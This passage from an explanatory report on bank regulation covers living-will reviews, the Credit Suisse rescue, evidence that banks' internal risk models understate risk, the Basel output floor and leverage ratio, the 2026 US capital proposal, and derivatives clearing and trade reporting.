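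The feedback letters give specific reasons to think the plans had improved, several of which Banking Dive quotes. Citigroup had built a new forecasting system that could produce financial statements for each material entity and run different scenarios. JPMorgan could now change the economic conditions in its simulation, and Bank of America could run its calculations for dates outside its normal reporting schedule. Goldman Sachs could break down its derivatives by individual trade and trading partner. These capabilities closely match what each bank could not do two years earlier.

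The agencies' review also seems to have become lighter. Moore & Van Allen notes that the agencies gave banks much less detailed instructions for their next plans and relied more on the banks' own risk managers and auditors to confirm that the banks had fixed the problems. The firm attributes this partly to deregulation and partly to staff shortages at the agencies.

Using banks' own checks had some precedent. In 2024, the agencies told Citigroup that it could show it had fixed its derivatives problem by reporting its internal tests and providing independent confirmation. But the agencies had found the problem with their own test, and the most convincing evidence of a fix would be Citigroup passing a similar test with another unfamiliar scenario.

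The 2025 plans were also targeted plans, which gave reviewers less to criticise than full ones. This can't explain the whole result, since the agencies found a shortcoming in Citigroup's 2021 plan, which was also targeted. The result for foreign banks is less informative. The Federal Reserve's *Agency Feedback Letters for 2026* (2026) lists a single template letter for 53 of them, so the agencies had little to say about any one of those banks.

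On the same day, Hill, by then the FDIC's chairman, said in *Statement by Chairman Travis Hill on Title I Feedback Letters* that the FDIC expected to discuss "reconsidering elements" of the plans with the Fed. His aims included removing or changing requirements "where the benefits do not justify the burdens". An agency that is trying to reduce the burden of the plans is less likely to look for new faults in them.

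Both explanations are probably right. The letters are good evidence that the four banks made real progress on derivatives, but the lack of new shortcomings is weaker evidence that the plans had no other serious problems. The agencies also did not say in their announcement whether Citigroup had fixed its older data problem.

Gould thought even this review went too far, and abstained when the FDIC's board voted on the letters. In a statement published by the OCC (2026), he called them "relatively benign" but objected to the growing list of requirements. Regulators had first asked for plans, then for proof that banks could carry them out, and then for systems to check that proof. He also argued that a real failure would almost certainly not follow the plan.

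That last point is persuasive, but it favours testing banks over abandoning the exercise. If a failure will not follow the plan, the bank must be able to recalculate its position when conditions change, which Citigroup could not do in 2024. Gould would prefer that banks update their plans only every five to ten years. A bank can change a great deal in that time, and supervisors would have fewer chances to discover a problem like Citigroup's. The agencies say they will do more testing when the next full plans arrive in 2027.

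### The FDIC's separate plans

The FDIC also requires plans from large insured banks, separate from those that Dodd-Frank requires from their parent companies. These plans are meant to help the FDIC when it takes over a bank. Gould doubts that the FDIC has the legal authority to require them, and thinks it should not ask a bank to plan the FDIC's own work. He points out that Silicon Valley Bank's failure in 2023 did not follow any plan.

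In June 2026, the FDIC proposed to require these plans from fewer banks and to ask for less information. Hill wanted less emphasis on long written accounts and more on information the FDIC would need during a failure, according to Orrick's *FDIC’s Hill previews bank resolution-planning, assessment changes* (2026). He also wanted to let larger banks pay lower deposit insurance fees if they could show they could quickly fill a virtual data room, an online collection of documents that potential buyers use to examine a bank.

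Some of this could improve supervisors' understanding, because a bank that can quickly produce its loan files is more useful to the FDIC than one that has described its filing system in detail. But the discount would be voluntary. The banks with the worst records would be the hardest for the FDIC to sell, and they might not seek the discount because they would have to spend the most to earn it.

### Credit Suisse

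In March 2023, customers were quickly withdrawing money from Credit Suisse, one of Switzerland's two giant international banks, and Silicon Valley Bank's failure had already frightened investors. The Swiss authorities had a plan that would have kept the bank open by imposing losses on its shareholders and bondholders. Instead, over a weekend, they arranged for its rival UBS to buy it, with public guarantees and emergency loans.

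Karin Keller-Sutter, then the Swiss finance minister, said that winding up Credit Suisse under its resolution plan would have been legally possible but that "the economic damage would be considerable". Gould quotes this as evidence that such plans have little practical use.

By that account, the Swiss plan would have failed the US standard for an orderly resolution, which must substantially reduce the risk of serious harm to the financial system. A plan that officials dare not use because of the harm it would cause does not meet that standard, even if it lists every subsidiary. The FDIC had rejected Credit Suisse's US plan in 2014, along with the other ten banks' plans, but that plan covered only its American operations.

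The Financial Stability Board, which brings together regulators from the major economies, was more positive. In its October 2023 review of the episode, it concluded that years of planning had given the Swiss authorities a workable alternative to the merger. It also called for more work, including on legal obstacles to imposing losses on bondholders in other countries and on the need for a reliable public source of emergency cash.

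The board helped to design the international standards for these plans, so it has an interest in defending them, but its argument is reasonable. A government that can credibly say it will wind up the bank has more bargaining power with a potential buyer, and it has a fallback if no sale goes through. US officials had no usable fallback when their search for a buyer for Lehman failed. But no one carried out the Swiss plan, so it is impossible to know whether it would have worked as well as the board believed.

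The episode also shows that, although a plan can describe what each subsidiary owns and how much cash it needs, it is much less reliable for predicting the reaction of frightened investors when a government imposes losses on them. US regulators had criticised banks' assumptions in 2014, including those about investors.

In 2026, the board repeated its support for resolution planning while Gould was calling for less of it, according to JD Supra's *Resolution Planning Faces Regulatory Uncertainty*. The Swiss authorities now depend on a resolution plan more than they did in 2023, because UBS is much larger than it was before the merger and no other Swiss bank of similar size could buy it.

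## Limits on banks' internal models

A living will contains a bank's own estimates of what it would need if it failed. Large banks also use internal models to produce many of the estimates that determine how much capital they must hold while they are healthy. Researchers have repeatedly found that these models underestimate risk, especially at banks that are short of capital. Regulators have mostly responded by limiting how far a model can lower a bank's capital requirement. US regulators have proposed that banks stop using the models for loans, and the Fed plans to vote on the final rules on December 10, 2026.

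### From a default estimate to a capital requirement

The first Basel accord, from 1988, sorted assets into a few broad groups with fixed risk weights. Nearly all loans to companies had a weight of 100%, so a bank had a reason to lend to a struggling restaurant chain, which would pay more interest, rather than to a profitable drug maker. Basel II, which took effect in Europe in 2007, was meant to fix this by letting banks estimate the risk of each loan themselves, using models their supervisors had approved.

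The main estimate is the probability that a borrower will default within the next year. In the simpler version of the rules, the bank supplies only this estimate and regulators set the other inputs. In the advanced version, the bank also estimates how much the borrower would owe at default and how much of that the bank would lose.

A formula in the accord turns these numbers into a risk weight. Suppose a bank estimates that a large company has a 1% chance of default. The formula calculates that about 14% of such borrowers would default in a year so bad that only one in a thousand would be worse. At the standard loss of 45% on each defaulted loan, the bank would lose 6.3% of what it lent. The formula subtracts 0.45%, the loss in an average year, because interest payments should cover that. It then increases the result by about a quarter to account for the loan's standard maturity of two and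 a half years, giving 7.4%. Dividing this by Basel's basic capital requirement of 8% gives a risk weight of 92%.

The same steps for other estimates give these results:

| Estimated chance of default | Risk weight | Capital for a $100 loan, at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 49.5% | $4.95 |
| 0.5% | 69.6% | $6.96 |
| 1% | 92.3% | $9.23 |
| 2% | 114.9% | $11.49 |
| 2.5% | 122.2% | $12.22 |

A bank that lowers its estimate of a borrower's chance of default from 1% to 0.5% needs $2.27 less capital for every $100 it lends. It can pay that money to shareholders or use it to support more loans. The risk weight changes fastest for the safest borrowers. Cutting an estimate of 0.5% by a quarter of a percentage point reduces the capital needed by about $2, while cutting an estimate of 2.5% by half a point reduces it by 73 cents.

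A supervisor would find it hard to prove the lower estimate wrong. With 200 such borrowers, the bank should see about two defaults a year if the true rate is 1%, and about one if it is 0.5%. A year with one or two defaults is consistent with either estimate.

### The same German firms at different banks

In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021) studied what happened when Germany introduced this system, using the central bank's register of loans of at least €1.5 million. Only 45 of the 1,603 banks adopted internal models, but these large banks accounted for about half the loans.

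German supervisors approved the models one loan portfolio at a time, over several years. A bank had to show that it had used a model internally for at least three years and that the model worked. In the meantime, the same bank had some loans whose capital requirement depended on its default estimates and others with fixed weights. It had to report estimates for both. The table compares the two groups of loans at the 45 banks from 2008 to 2012:

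| | Estimate set the capital requirement | Estimate did not affect it |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimated default rate | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Actual default rate, by year | 2.1% to 3.0% | 1.9% to 2.6% |
| Average risk weight | 49.0% | 61.6% |
| Average interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |

The banks underestimated default risk where doing so reduced the capital they needed, while their other estimates were about right or slightly too high. They also charged higher interest on the loans they had rated as safer, which suggests that some bank staff knew the real risk. Behn and colleagues calculate that if the formula had used actual default rates, the banks would have needed €34.7 billion more capital for these loans, an increase of 76%.

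The estimates were too low during Germany's recovery as well as its recession, when defaults normally exceed estimates. The two groups of loans could also have had different kinds of borrowers, so the researchers looked at firms that had borrowed from two banks, where only one bank's estimate affected its capital requirement. That bank's estimate of the firm's chance of defaulting within a year was 22% to 29% lower than the other bank's, which cut its capital requirement by 12.5% to 17.5%.

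When an existing loan moved to the new system, its estimate did not change significantly, so the banks don't seem to have simply rewritten their figures. But by 2010, estimates were too low by about one percentage point more for loans made in the year after the reform than for loans made in the year before. One possible reason is that much of what a bank knows about a borrower never appears in the accounts. A loan officer who has heard that a firm is about to lose its biggest customer can leave that out of the rating without falsifying anything.

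German supervisors had approved all these models, and banks had to check them each year. But many banks had more than 100 models with thousands of parameters. The approved models were also better than the others at ranking borrowers by their likelihood of default, so an examiner who tested that ranking would have been impressed and could have missed that all the estimates were too low.

### American banks that shared a loan

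Large companies often borrow from a group of banks that each provide part of a single loan. US regulators collect each bank's default estimate for these shared loans. *Banks’ Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2014) uses these data to compare 15 banks' estimates for 14,870 loans between 2010 and 2013.

The banks that regularly gave estimates below the middle of the group tended to have the least capital. The gap between the estimates of a bank with little capital and one with plenty could reach one percentage point, which would change risk-weighted assets by about a third for a typical loan.

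Plosser and Santos also compared each bank with itself over time, to allow for the possibility that some banks are simply more optimistic and so both hold less capital and expect fewer defaults. The link between low capital and low default estimates remained. The low estimates were concentrated in loans to private companies, whose condition is hardest for outsiders to check. Estimates from banks with little capital also explained the loans' interest rates less well, so they seem to have contained less information.

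This evidence is weaker than the German evidence in one way, because some of the 15 banks were still running their models alongside the old rules, and the models' estimates did not yet determine their capital requirements. But these banks expected to use the models soon, so they already had a reason to make the estimates favourable.

The two studies differ on which loans have the worst estimates. In Germany, banks understated risk most for their safest borrowers, while in the United States, banks with little capital understated it most for risky ones. Both groups of researchers explain their result by the shape of the Basel formula. An explanation that fits both patterns isn't very informative, but the finding that banks understated risk doesn't depend on it.

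Banks can also honestly reach different estimates for the same loan. In *Banking on Disagreement*, Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues traced such differences in banks' reports to the Fed partly to credit models, partly to private information and partly to incentives. If two banks report estimates of 0.5% and 1% for one borrower, a supervisor therefore has good reason to ask questions, but cannot assume that the lower estimate is dishonest.

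### Models of trading losses

Trading models are much easier to check than loan models, because it takes years to find out whether a loan will default, but a bank knows every evening how much its traders have lost. The usual measure of trading risk has been value-at-risk, a loss that the bank expects to exceed on only one trading day in 100. If a bank reports a value-at-risk of $10 million and loses $12 million in a day, it has had a breach.

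*The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) covers 497 quarterly reports from large American, European and Canadian banks between 2002 and 2013. A quarter has about 63 trading days, so an accurate model should produce 0.63 breaches per quarter, or one per 100 days. The average was close to this, at 0.54, but it combined 0.09 before the crisis, 1.52 from 2007 to 2009 and 0.15 afterwards. The models were too cautious in calm markets and underestimated losses during the crisis, when accurate estimates were most needed.

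That could have been bad luck, since few people foresaw how far prices would move, so Begley and colleagues compared banks within the same quarter. A bank whose capital had fallen by a typical amount (one standard deviation) had 1.17 more breaches in the following quarter, about twice the overall average. A shortage of capital may lead a bank's traders to take more or less risk, and the bank's reported risk should change accordingly, but its losses should not exceed its own estimate more often. Begley and colleagues also found that when a bank was short of capital, its reported risk responded less to recent swings in the market.

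Regulators punish breaches by raising a bank's capital requirement for trading. The requirement is normally three times the bank's estimated loss over ten days, but the multiplier rises to as much as four if the bank has ten or more breaches in a year. This penalty comes later and is rather small. If a bank reports an estimate of $100 million when an honest one would be $130 million, it needs $300 million of capital instead of $390 million. If it is caught and the multiplier rises to four, it needs $400 million, only $10 million more than an honest bank. By then it may have found it easier to raise money. Supervisors can also withdraw approval of the model, which is a more serious threat, but they must choose to do so.

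Breaches also affect a bank's later behaviour. Banks just over the limit of four a year, above which the multiplier starts to rise, had almost five times as many breaches in the next quarter as banks just under it. They had already incurred part of the penalty, so they had less to lose from further breaches.

The penalty is still in use. In 2025, JPMorgan's multiplier rose after its losses exceeded its model's estimates too often, according to Global Trading's *JP Morgan slapped with capital penalty*. Bankers blamed volatile markets after new tariffs. They may have been right, because an unlucky bank can have as many breaches as one whose model is too optimistic. A bank can also change its model, as JPMorgan did in 2012 for a portfolio that went on to lose about $6.2 billion.

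### One portfolio at many banks

The Basel Committee's *Regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets in the banking book* (2013) reported considerable variation in banks' average risk weights. Most of it was explained by differences in the assets they held, but differences in the practices of banks and supervisors also contributed. To separate the two, the Committee asked 32 large international banks to assess the same borrowers. The differences in practice could move a 10% capital ratio by up to two percentage points in either direction, although the effect was smaller for most banks.

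Many of the borrowers in the exercise were very safe, so banks were likely to disagree about their risk even in good faith. A bank that puts a company's annual chance of default at 0.03% needs about half as much capital as one that puts it at 0.1%. Over ten years, 200 such companies would have about two defaults at the higher rate and probably one or none at the lower. Few banks have enough records to tell which rate is right.

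The results for trading were more extreme. Fifteen banks calculated the risk of identical imaginary portfolios, and *Bank analysts spooked by huge gulfs in Basel RWA review* reports that some of their figures were 3% of the median and others were more than 2,500% of it. In a second exercise, the Basel Committee found that banks usually disagreed more about complicated positions. It also warned that imaginary portfolios show potential rather than actual differences between banks' figures. For example, a bank may have a poor model for a product it never trades.

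These exercises help supervisors as the 2009 stress test did, because an unusual estimate is easy to notice next to 31 others. They don't show which estimate is correct. If regulators used the exercises to set requirements, a bank would have a reason to guess the other banks' estimates, and Plosser and Santos warn that formal comparisons could have this effect. The estimates would then agree more closely without being more accurate.

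### The output floor

The final part of Basel III, which the Basel Committee agreed in 2017, restricts banks' internal models. Banks may not use them for some assets, and may not estimate a company's probability of default at less than 0.05%. The most important restriction is the output floor, which prevents a bank's risk-weighted assets from falling below 72.5% of the amount given by the regulator's standard formula. Governments settled on that percentage as a compromise.

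Suppose the standard formula gives a bank $100 billion of risk-weighted assets, and its own models give $60 billion:

| Method | Risk-weighted assets | Capital at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Standard formula | $100 billion | $10 billion |
| Bank's models | $60 billion | $6 billion |
| Bank's models with the output floor | $72.5 billion | $7.25 billion |

The floor adds $1.25 billion to the capital the bank must hold, but it does not help anyone find out how risky the assets are. The bank reports $72.5 billion in risk-weighted assets whether the correct figure is $50 billion or $95 billion. If it is $50 billion, the models were already too cautious and the bank now holds $2.25 billion more capital than it needs. If it is $95 billion, the bank is $2.25 billion short.

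The floor changes what the bank gains from a low estimate. If its models give $60 billion, below the $72.5 billion floor, it would save no capital by lowering the estimate to $50 billion and lose none by raising it to $70 billion. The bank therefore has less reason to be dishonest, but also less reason to spend money on better models. A bank whose models give $85 billion can still save capital by lowering the estimate to $72.5 billion.

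The floor applies to the bank's total, so a very low estimate in one business can go unnoticed if the others are high. But banks must publish both the modelled and the standard figures for each type of risk, and supervisors can use large gaps between them to decide which models to examine first.

### The leverage ratio

The leverage ratio divides a bank's capital by its total assets and some other commitments, without risk weights. The small bank from the beginning of this report, with $100 of assets and $6 of capital, has a leverage ratio of 6%. Lowering a risk weight in its model could raise its capital ratio but wouldn't change its leverage ratio. If the bank then paid $2 to its shareholders, the leverage ratio would fall to about 4.1%. A minimum leverage ratio of 5% would prevent the payment, regardless of the model's risk weights.

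Supervisors can apply the leverage ratio with almost no understanding of the bank, but it is crude for the same reason. If the small bank sold its $20 of government bonds and lent the money to property developers, its leverage ratio would still be 6%.

Basel III sets a minimum leverage ratio of 3%. The United States used to require 5% from its largest banking groups and 6% from the insured banks they own, but regulators eased these requirements in November 2025. According to FindKnowDo's *Banking Agencies Ease Capital Requirements*, a banking group must now meet the 3% minimum plus half of one version of its surcharge for global importance. A group with a 2% surcharge would need 4% in total. The total requirement for the insured banks is capped at 4% (Orrick, 2025). The change became compulsory in April 2026. Regulators expected it to lower requirements by less than 2% for the groups, which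 other rules still restrict, and by more for their insured banks.

Regulators changed the leverage ratio because the old one discouraged safe activities, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies issue final rule to modify certain regulatory capital standards* (2025). A bank that bought $100 billion of US government bonds might need $5 billion of capital to hold them, even though the government would almost certainly not default. If the leverage ratio was its tightest capital requirement, the bank could earn more on the same capital by making risky loans. It might also refuse to buy government bonds in a panic, when the market most needed buyers.

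This is a real disadvantage, but the change makes risk weights more important. Greg Baer, who runs the Bank Policy Institute, welcomed the new rule because risk-based requirements would now determine how much capital the banks need, instead of the leverage ratio. If the risk weights are wrong, the leverage ratio will now limit a bank only after it has taken on more debt.

Small banks can choose to meet a higher leverage ratio instead of calculating risk weights. The Federal Reserve staff memo *Final rule to modify the community bank leverage ratio* (2026) recommended lowering that ratio from 9% to 8%.

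### The case for simple rules

Andrew Haldane and Vasileios Madouros, then at the Bank of England, argued in a 2012 speech, *The Dog and the Frisbee*, that regulators were wrong to answer complicated banks with complicated rules. The Basel accords had grown from 30 pages in the first to more than 600 in the third. The speech's title refers to a dog's ability to catch a frisbee without knowing any physics, by following a simple rule about where to run.

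Haldane and Madouros's argument is partly statistical. Estimating a model with thousands of parameters takes a great deal of data, and banks have records of only a few crises. Such a model can fit the past closely and still predict badly, because it has also fitted random variation in the data. Haldane and Madouros looked at about 100 large banks at the end of 2006 to see which measure would have identified the ones that later got into trouble. The leverage ratio did so fairly well, while the risk-weighted ratio was of little use.

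In *The Bankers' New Clothes* (2013), the economists Anat Admati and Martin Hellwig proposed that banks fund 20% to 30% of their assets with shareholders' money. They think banks resist this mainly because borrowing is artificially cheap for them, both because lenders expect the government to rescue banks and because interest payments reduce banks' taxes. A bank with $25 of capital for every $100 of assets could survive very large errors by its managers and supervisors. Its shareholders would also have more to lose, which should make them more careful about the risks it takes.

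The main objection to crude rules is that banks respond by buying riskier assets, as they did under the first Basel accord. Suppose that, after costs but before any losses, safe loans earn a bank 1% and risky ones 2%. If both need $5 of capital per $100, the safe loan returns 20% on that capital and the risky one 40%. The difference matters less with much more capital, because at $25 per $100 the returns are 4% and 8%, and shareholders bear nearly all the losses.

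The historical test is also less conclusive than it looks, because most countries had no leverage requirement in 2006 and most banks therefore had little reason to manipulate the ratio. Lehman nevertheless used Repo 105 to manipulate its leverage just to impress investors. A measure can become less reliable once it determines how much capital a bank must hold, as happened with the German default estimates.

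Behn and colleagues think their evidence supports simpler rules that leave banks less discretion, although they did not weigh the harm from biased models against benefits such as additional lending. They also found that the rule allowing models, which was meant to reward careful lending, favored large banks. Only the largest banks could afford the models, and they increased their lending by about 9% relative to smaller ones.

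Most regulators now use both leverage and risk-weighted capital ratios. A bank that understates its risks will eventually reach the leverage limit, and one that accumulates risky assets will reach the risk-weighted limit. The combination works best when the two limits are close together, since otherwise one of them rarely has any effect.

### Europe and Britain

The European Union began applying the output floor in January 2025, at 50%. It rises in steps to 72.5% in 2030, with temporary concessions for some mortgages and for loans to companies without a credit rating. Britain plans to start in January 2027 and also reach 72.5% in 2030. Both still let banks use internal models for many loans, within the new restrictions. Both have also postponed parts of the new trading rules, partly because they did not want to move before the United States. Grant Thornton's *The Tower of Basel III* describes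 the result as fragmented.

According to the Basel Committee's *RCAP Thematic assessments* page, countries must still fully implement the reforms before the Committee can assess whether the reforms have made banks' figures more consistent.

### The American proposal of March 2026

US law already restricts internal models more than the output floor would. Since the Dodd-Frank reforms, the largest banks have had to meet their capital ratio requirements under both their own models and a standard formula. This is like an output floor of 100%, although the standard formula is old and fairly crude.

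In 2023, US regulators proposed rules that would have raised requirements for the affected banks by 16%. Banks campaigned against the plan, and a milder 2024 version would have raised requirements for the largest banks by 9%, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026). Regulators adopted neither.

The current proposal, from March 2026, would replace the two calculations with one. According to RegAlert's *Regulatory Capital Rule* (2026), it would replace internal models for credit and operational risk with more detailed standard weights. Banks could still use models for trading if regulators approved them, and there would be no output floor. Separate proposals would change the surcharge for the most important global banks and the standard formula that most other banks use.

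Unlike the earlier versions, this package would lower capital requirements. A Fed official put the reduction at $20 billion to $21 billion across all banks, not counting the changes to stress tests and the leverage ratio. National Mortgage News' *Basel, G-SIB proposals lower bank capital across the board* puts the cumulative reduction for the most important global banks at close to 6%, or $60 billion. Barr called the reductions "unnecessary and unwise". He thinks the United States could adopt the Basel rules and refine the surcharge without materially weakening capital requirements.

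Supporters of the proposals say that the rules have become too strict or out of date in places. The Federal Reserve's *Open Board Meeting Transcript* (2026) makes the case that almost two decades have passed since the crisis and some of the rules that followed may need adjusting. In *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital*, an article for investors, Gayed (2026) adds that the 2023 plan could have driven lending into private credit funds. That would have hurt supervisors' understanding, because they know much less about those funds than about banks.

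Regulators can decide whether to use models separately from how much capital to require. They could drop the models and set the standard weights high enough to leave requirements unchanged, which is roughly what Barr wants. They could also keep the models and lower the requirements.

Bowman told Congress on December 1 that she expected the Fed to finish the rules that month (Schroeder 2026, *Fed set to finalize ‘Basel’ bank capital rules by end of year*). Gayed cites a Fed notice that the board will vote at a public meeting on December 10.

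If the Fed approves the proposal as written, trading will be the main area where large US banks' own models still set their capital. The lack of a floor there is a risk, given what Begley and colleagues found about banks short of capital. Supervisors have some protection because they can check trading models against daily results, and the Fed's stress test applies its own market shock. The proposal would also exempt more banks from the trading rules by raising the threshold from $1 billion to $5 billion of trading assets and liabilities.

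For loans, supervisors would no longer rely on a bank's default estimates to set its capital, but they would learn little about any particular borrower from the new standard weights. Banks will presumably keep their models, which they need to decide whom to lend to and what interest to charge. Supervisors could still ask for the estimates, and might learn more from them than before. In Germany, the same banks that underestimated defaults when doing so reduced their required capital gave fairly accurate estimates when it did not.

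## Central clearing and reporting of derivatives

When Lehman failed, officials had no list of who would lose money on which derivatives contracts. A year later, G20 leaders agreed that firms should report their over-the-counter derivatives to databases called trade repositories and pass the standardised ones through clearing houses.

Clearing mainly limits the damage from a default, whether or not a supervisor saw it coming. Reporting is meant to help supervisors understand who owes what to whom. Clearing made progress much sooner than reporting. By 2016, clearing houses handled most interest rate derivatives, but at the end of 2025 about a tenth of European reports still had no matching report from the other side of the trade.

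### From a private contract to a cleared one

Suppose Bank A agrees to pay Bank B a fixed interest rate on $100 million for five years, and B agrees to pay A a floating rate on the same amount. This is an interest rate swap, the largest type of derivative by notional value. The banks send the trade to a clearing house, also called a central counterparty, which replaces their contract with two new ones. A has a swap with the clearing house, and the clearing house has the opposite swap with B. If A defaults, the clearing house still owes B the payments due under their swap.

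The clearing house is not exposed to changes in interest rates, because whatever it loses on one contract it gains on another. It is at risk only if a member stops paying, and it collects two kinds of collateral to protect itself.

Variation margin settles each day's gains and losses. If interest rates fall and the swap becomes worth $1 million less to A, A pays $1 million to the clearing house, which passes it on to B, so A cannot build up a large unpaid debt over several years.

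Initial margin covers losses in the days after A stops paying. The clearing house needs time to sell A's swap to another member, and the price may move against it before it finds a buyer. A therefore hands over, say, $3 million at the start. If the clearing house loses $2 million on the sale, it takes that from the $3 million and returns the rest.

If it loses more than $3 million, other money covers the difference in a fixed order. A's own contribution to the default fund, a pool that all members pay into, usually goes first. The clearing house then uses some of its own capital, followed by the other members' contributions. If the fund runs out, most clearing houses can demand more money from the surviving members.

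None of this requires a supervisor to judge whether A is a well-run bank. But the clearing house needs a good model of its own to estimate how far prices could move and how hard A's position would be to sell.

Lehman's cleared trades show that central clearing can handle a large bank's default. According to the Bank for International Settlements' *Two defaults at CCPs, 10 years apart* (2018), Lehman had 66,390 interest rate swaps at a London clearing house, with a notional value of $9 trillion. Unwinding them used about a third of the margin Lehman had posted, and neither the clearing house nor its other members lost anything. With one exception, clearing houses elsewhere dealt with Lehman's positions within weeks and without exhausting its collateral. Many of its uncleared contracts, however, took years to terminate.

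### Three debts and one clearing house

Clearing also shrinks the debts themselves. Suppose A owes B $100, B owes C $90, and C owes A $80. No two of these firms owe each other money in both directions, so no pair can cancel anything between themselves. A clearing house that takes over all three debts can cancel most of them:

| Firm | Owes | Should receive | After clearing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | $80 | Pays $20 |
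| B | $90 | $100 | Receives $10 |
| C | $80 | $90 | Receives $10 |

Clearing replaces the three firms' $270 of debts with a $20 payment from A to the clearing house, which pays $10 each to B and C. If A fails before clearing, B could lose $100 and might then be unable to pay C. If A fails afterwards, the most anyone can lose is $20, and the clearing house has A's initial margin to cover it.

To foresee the effects of A's failure in the uncleared version, a supervisor would need to find all three debts and work out the chain. In the cleared version, it only has to ask the clearing house. So clearing improves supervisors' understanding of the links between firms, but only for cleared contracts, because the clearing house does not know what else A owns or owes.

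### How much of the market is cleared

*Key Trends in the Size and Composition of OTC Derivatives Markets* (2026), published by ISDA, the industry's trade association, reports that 78.8% of interest rate derivatives and 70.2% of credit default swaps (which pay out if a borrower defaults) were centrally cleared at the end of 2025, measured by notional value.

These percentages are a little too high, because the clearing house turns one trade between two dealers into two. Suppose dealers make ten equal trades and clear six of them. The statistics then show 12 cleared contracts and four uncleared ones, or 75%, although the dealers cleared only 60% of their trades. Statisticians correct for this by assuming that every cleared contract began as a trade between dealers. The result is a minimum, since some contracts did not begin that way. The table compares ISDA's minimum for 2025 with earlier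 ones from the FSB's *Review of OTC derivatives market reforms* (2017), by the Financial Stability Board:

| | Before the reforms | End of 2016 | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interest rate derivatives | 24% (end of 2008) | 61% | 64.9% |
| Credit default swaps | 5% (mid-2009) | 28% | 54.0% |

The share of interest rate swaps cleared before the reforms is uncertain. Statisticians estimated the 24% figure by working backwards from the growth of one clearing house, LCH. The IMF (2010) put the share at about 45% at the end of 2009. If that figure counts cleared trades twice, the same correction would reduce it to about 29%, much closer to 24%. On any of these figures, dealers were clearing a substantial share of interest rate swaps before any law required it. The reforms made more difference to credit default swaps, which hardly anyone cleared before.

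Clearing increased partly because of the clearing requirements and partly because regulators made uncleared derivatives more expensive by requiring more capital and margin for them. The FSB found that clearing had grown even for some contracts that firms were free to leave uncleared, such as inflation swaps.

Firms could in theory avoid clearing by changing a contract's terms so that it no longer counts as standardised. Most authorities told the FSB that they had seen no evidence of this. The exception was South Korea, where some branches of foreign banks had altered the terms of swaps in won before foreign authorities recognised the Korean clearing house. They did this less after it was recognised.

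Much of the derivatives market is still not centrally cleared. In 2017, the FSB found that clearing had made little progress in currency, commodity and equity derivatives. The investment firm Archegos, which collapsed in 2021, had used uncleared equity swaps. Some contracts are too unusual for a clearing house to value or sell quickly, and requiring it to clear them could endanger it. If a bank fails with many such contracts, someone still has to wind them down one trading partner at a time, which is why living wills cover derivatives in such detail.

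For uncleared contracts, regulators rely on margin that the two parties collect from each other. ISDA found that the leading firms held $524.7 billion of initial margin for these contracts at the end of 2025, more than the $423.5 billion that the major clearing houses required for interest rate and credit derivatives. One likely reason is that debts to dozens of separate partners cancel out much less than debts to one clearing house.

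### What a trade repository receives

In the European Union, both parties to a derivative must report it to a trade repository by the next business day, and report again whenever they change or end the contract. The reports identify the parties and the product, and include the maturity date, current value and collateral. The repository checks the reports, tries to match the two parties' versions, and passes the data to the authorities, along with a daily list of every contract still open.

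According to the *2025 Report on quality and use of data* (2026) by ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, the repositories held about 35 million open records on an average day in 2025 and received 53 million new or updated ones. Some 184,000 firms and other parties had contracts to report.

A supervisor with access to a repository can look up a firm's contracts without asking the firm. This avoids the problem New York Fed officials faced with Lehman, when they feared that a request would cause alarm.

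Only a few EU bodies, including ESMA and the European Banking Authority, can see all reported derivatives transactions. National regulators see those of the firms, trading venues and clearing houses they supervise, and central banks mainly see positions in their own currency. A national supervisor that wants to know who else is exposed to one of its banks' trading partners may therefore need another authority's help.

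### Why nobody could add up the early data

Suppose a supervisor wants to know how much a bank would have to pay if a certain company defaulted. Three dealers have bought protection from the bank. One reports the amount as 5,000,000, another reports it as 5 in a column for millions, and the third reports it in euros. Each describes the product with its own internal code. A person could interpret three such reports, but a computer cannot add up thousands of them without instructions for each dealer's system. Where both sides report, the total also counts each trade twice unless the computer can tell which reports describe the same trade.

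The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates most US swaps, started to receive reports on interest rate and credit swaps at the beginning of 2013. That March, CFTC commissioner O'Malia told compliance officers and lawyers that the data was "not usable in its current form" (O'Malia 2013, *CFTC's Implementation of Dodd-Frank*). The agency's staff had said they could not find the "London Whale", the trader behind JPMorgan's huge loss on credit derivatives the year before, in the files.

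O'Malia blamed the CFTC's haste. The agency had told firms what to report but not in what format, so more than 70 dealers each sent data in the format of their internal systems. The rules also required over 1,000 fields for each swap, and many arrived empty. The CFTC was receiving data on only thousands of swaps a day, but none of its programs could load the data without crashing.

O'Malia persistently criticized how the CFTC carried out the reforms, and the system was less than three months old when he spoke. But more than a year after reporting began, he said the agency still could not use the data to measure firms' exposures, according to WatersTechnology's *CFTC Unable to Perform “Basic” Analysis of Swap Data*.

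Regulators in other countries had similar trouble. Markets Media's *FSB highlights trade reporting problems* describes an FSB progress report that found authorities still struggling to access, use and combine repository data. By early 2017, authorities collectively had access to data on about 30 million open contracts, up from fewer than 10 million in 2013. But repositories in different countries recorded the details differently, and some countries' laws prevented firms from reporting fully or authorities from sharing what they received.

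### What the rewritten rules have fixed

Supervisors can combine derivatives reports into a usable total only if the reports use common names for the parties, products and data fields. The legal entity identifier gives each party a common name. In 2024, the European Union rewrote its reporting rules to standardize product names and data fields. Firms must now send every report in the same electronic format and use a global product code, the unique product identifier, for derivatives without a securities code.

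After the change, repositories at first rejected nearly 25% of reports because of errors, and some records went missing, according to WatersTechnology's *Regis-TR and the Emir Refit blame game*. Rejections are not entirely a bad sign, since a repository that accepts anything ends up with poor data like the CFTC's in 2013. A-Team Insight reports that the rate of rejections for errors in individual fields fell from about 20% to between 1% and 2.5% over the first year.

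Data can pass these checks and still be wrong, so ESMA also looks for contradictions and gaps in what the repositories accept:

| Problem | Share of records in mid-2024 | Share at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| No matching report from the other side | about 30% | 10–12% |
| The two sides' counts of open positions disagree | 55% | 10–12% |
| Valuation out of date | 25% | under 5% |
| Maturity date blank or abnormal | about 11% | about 2% |

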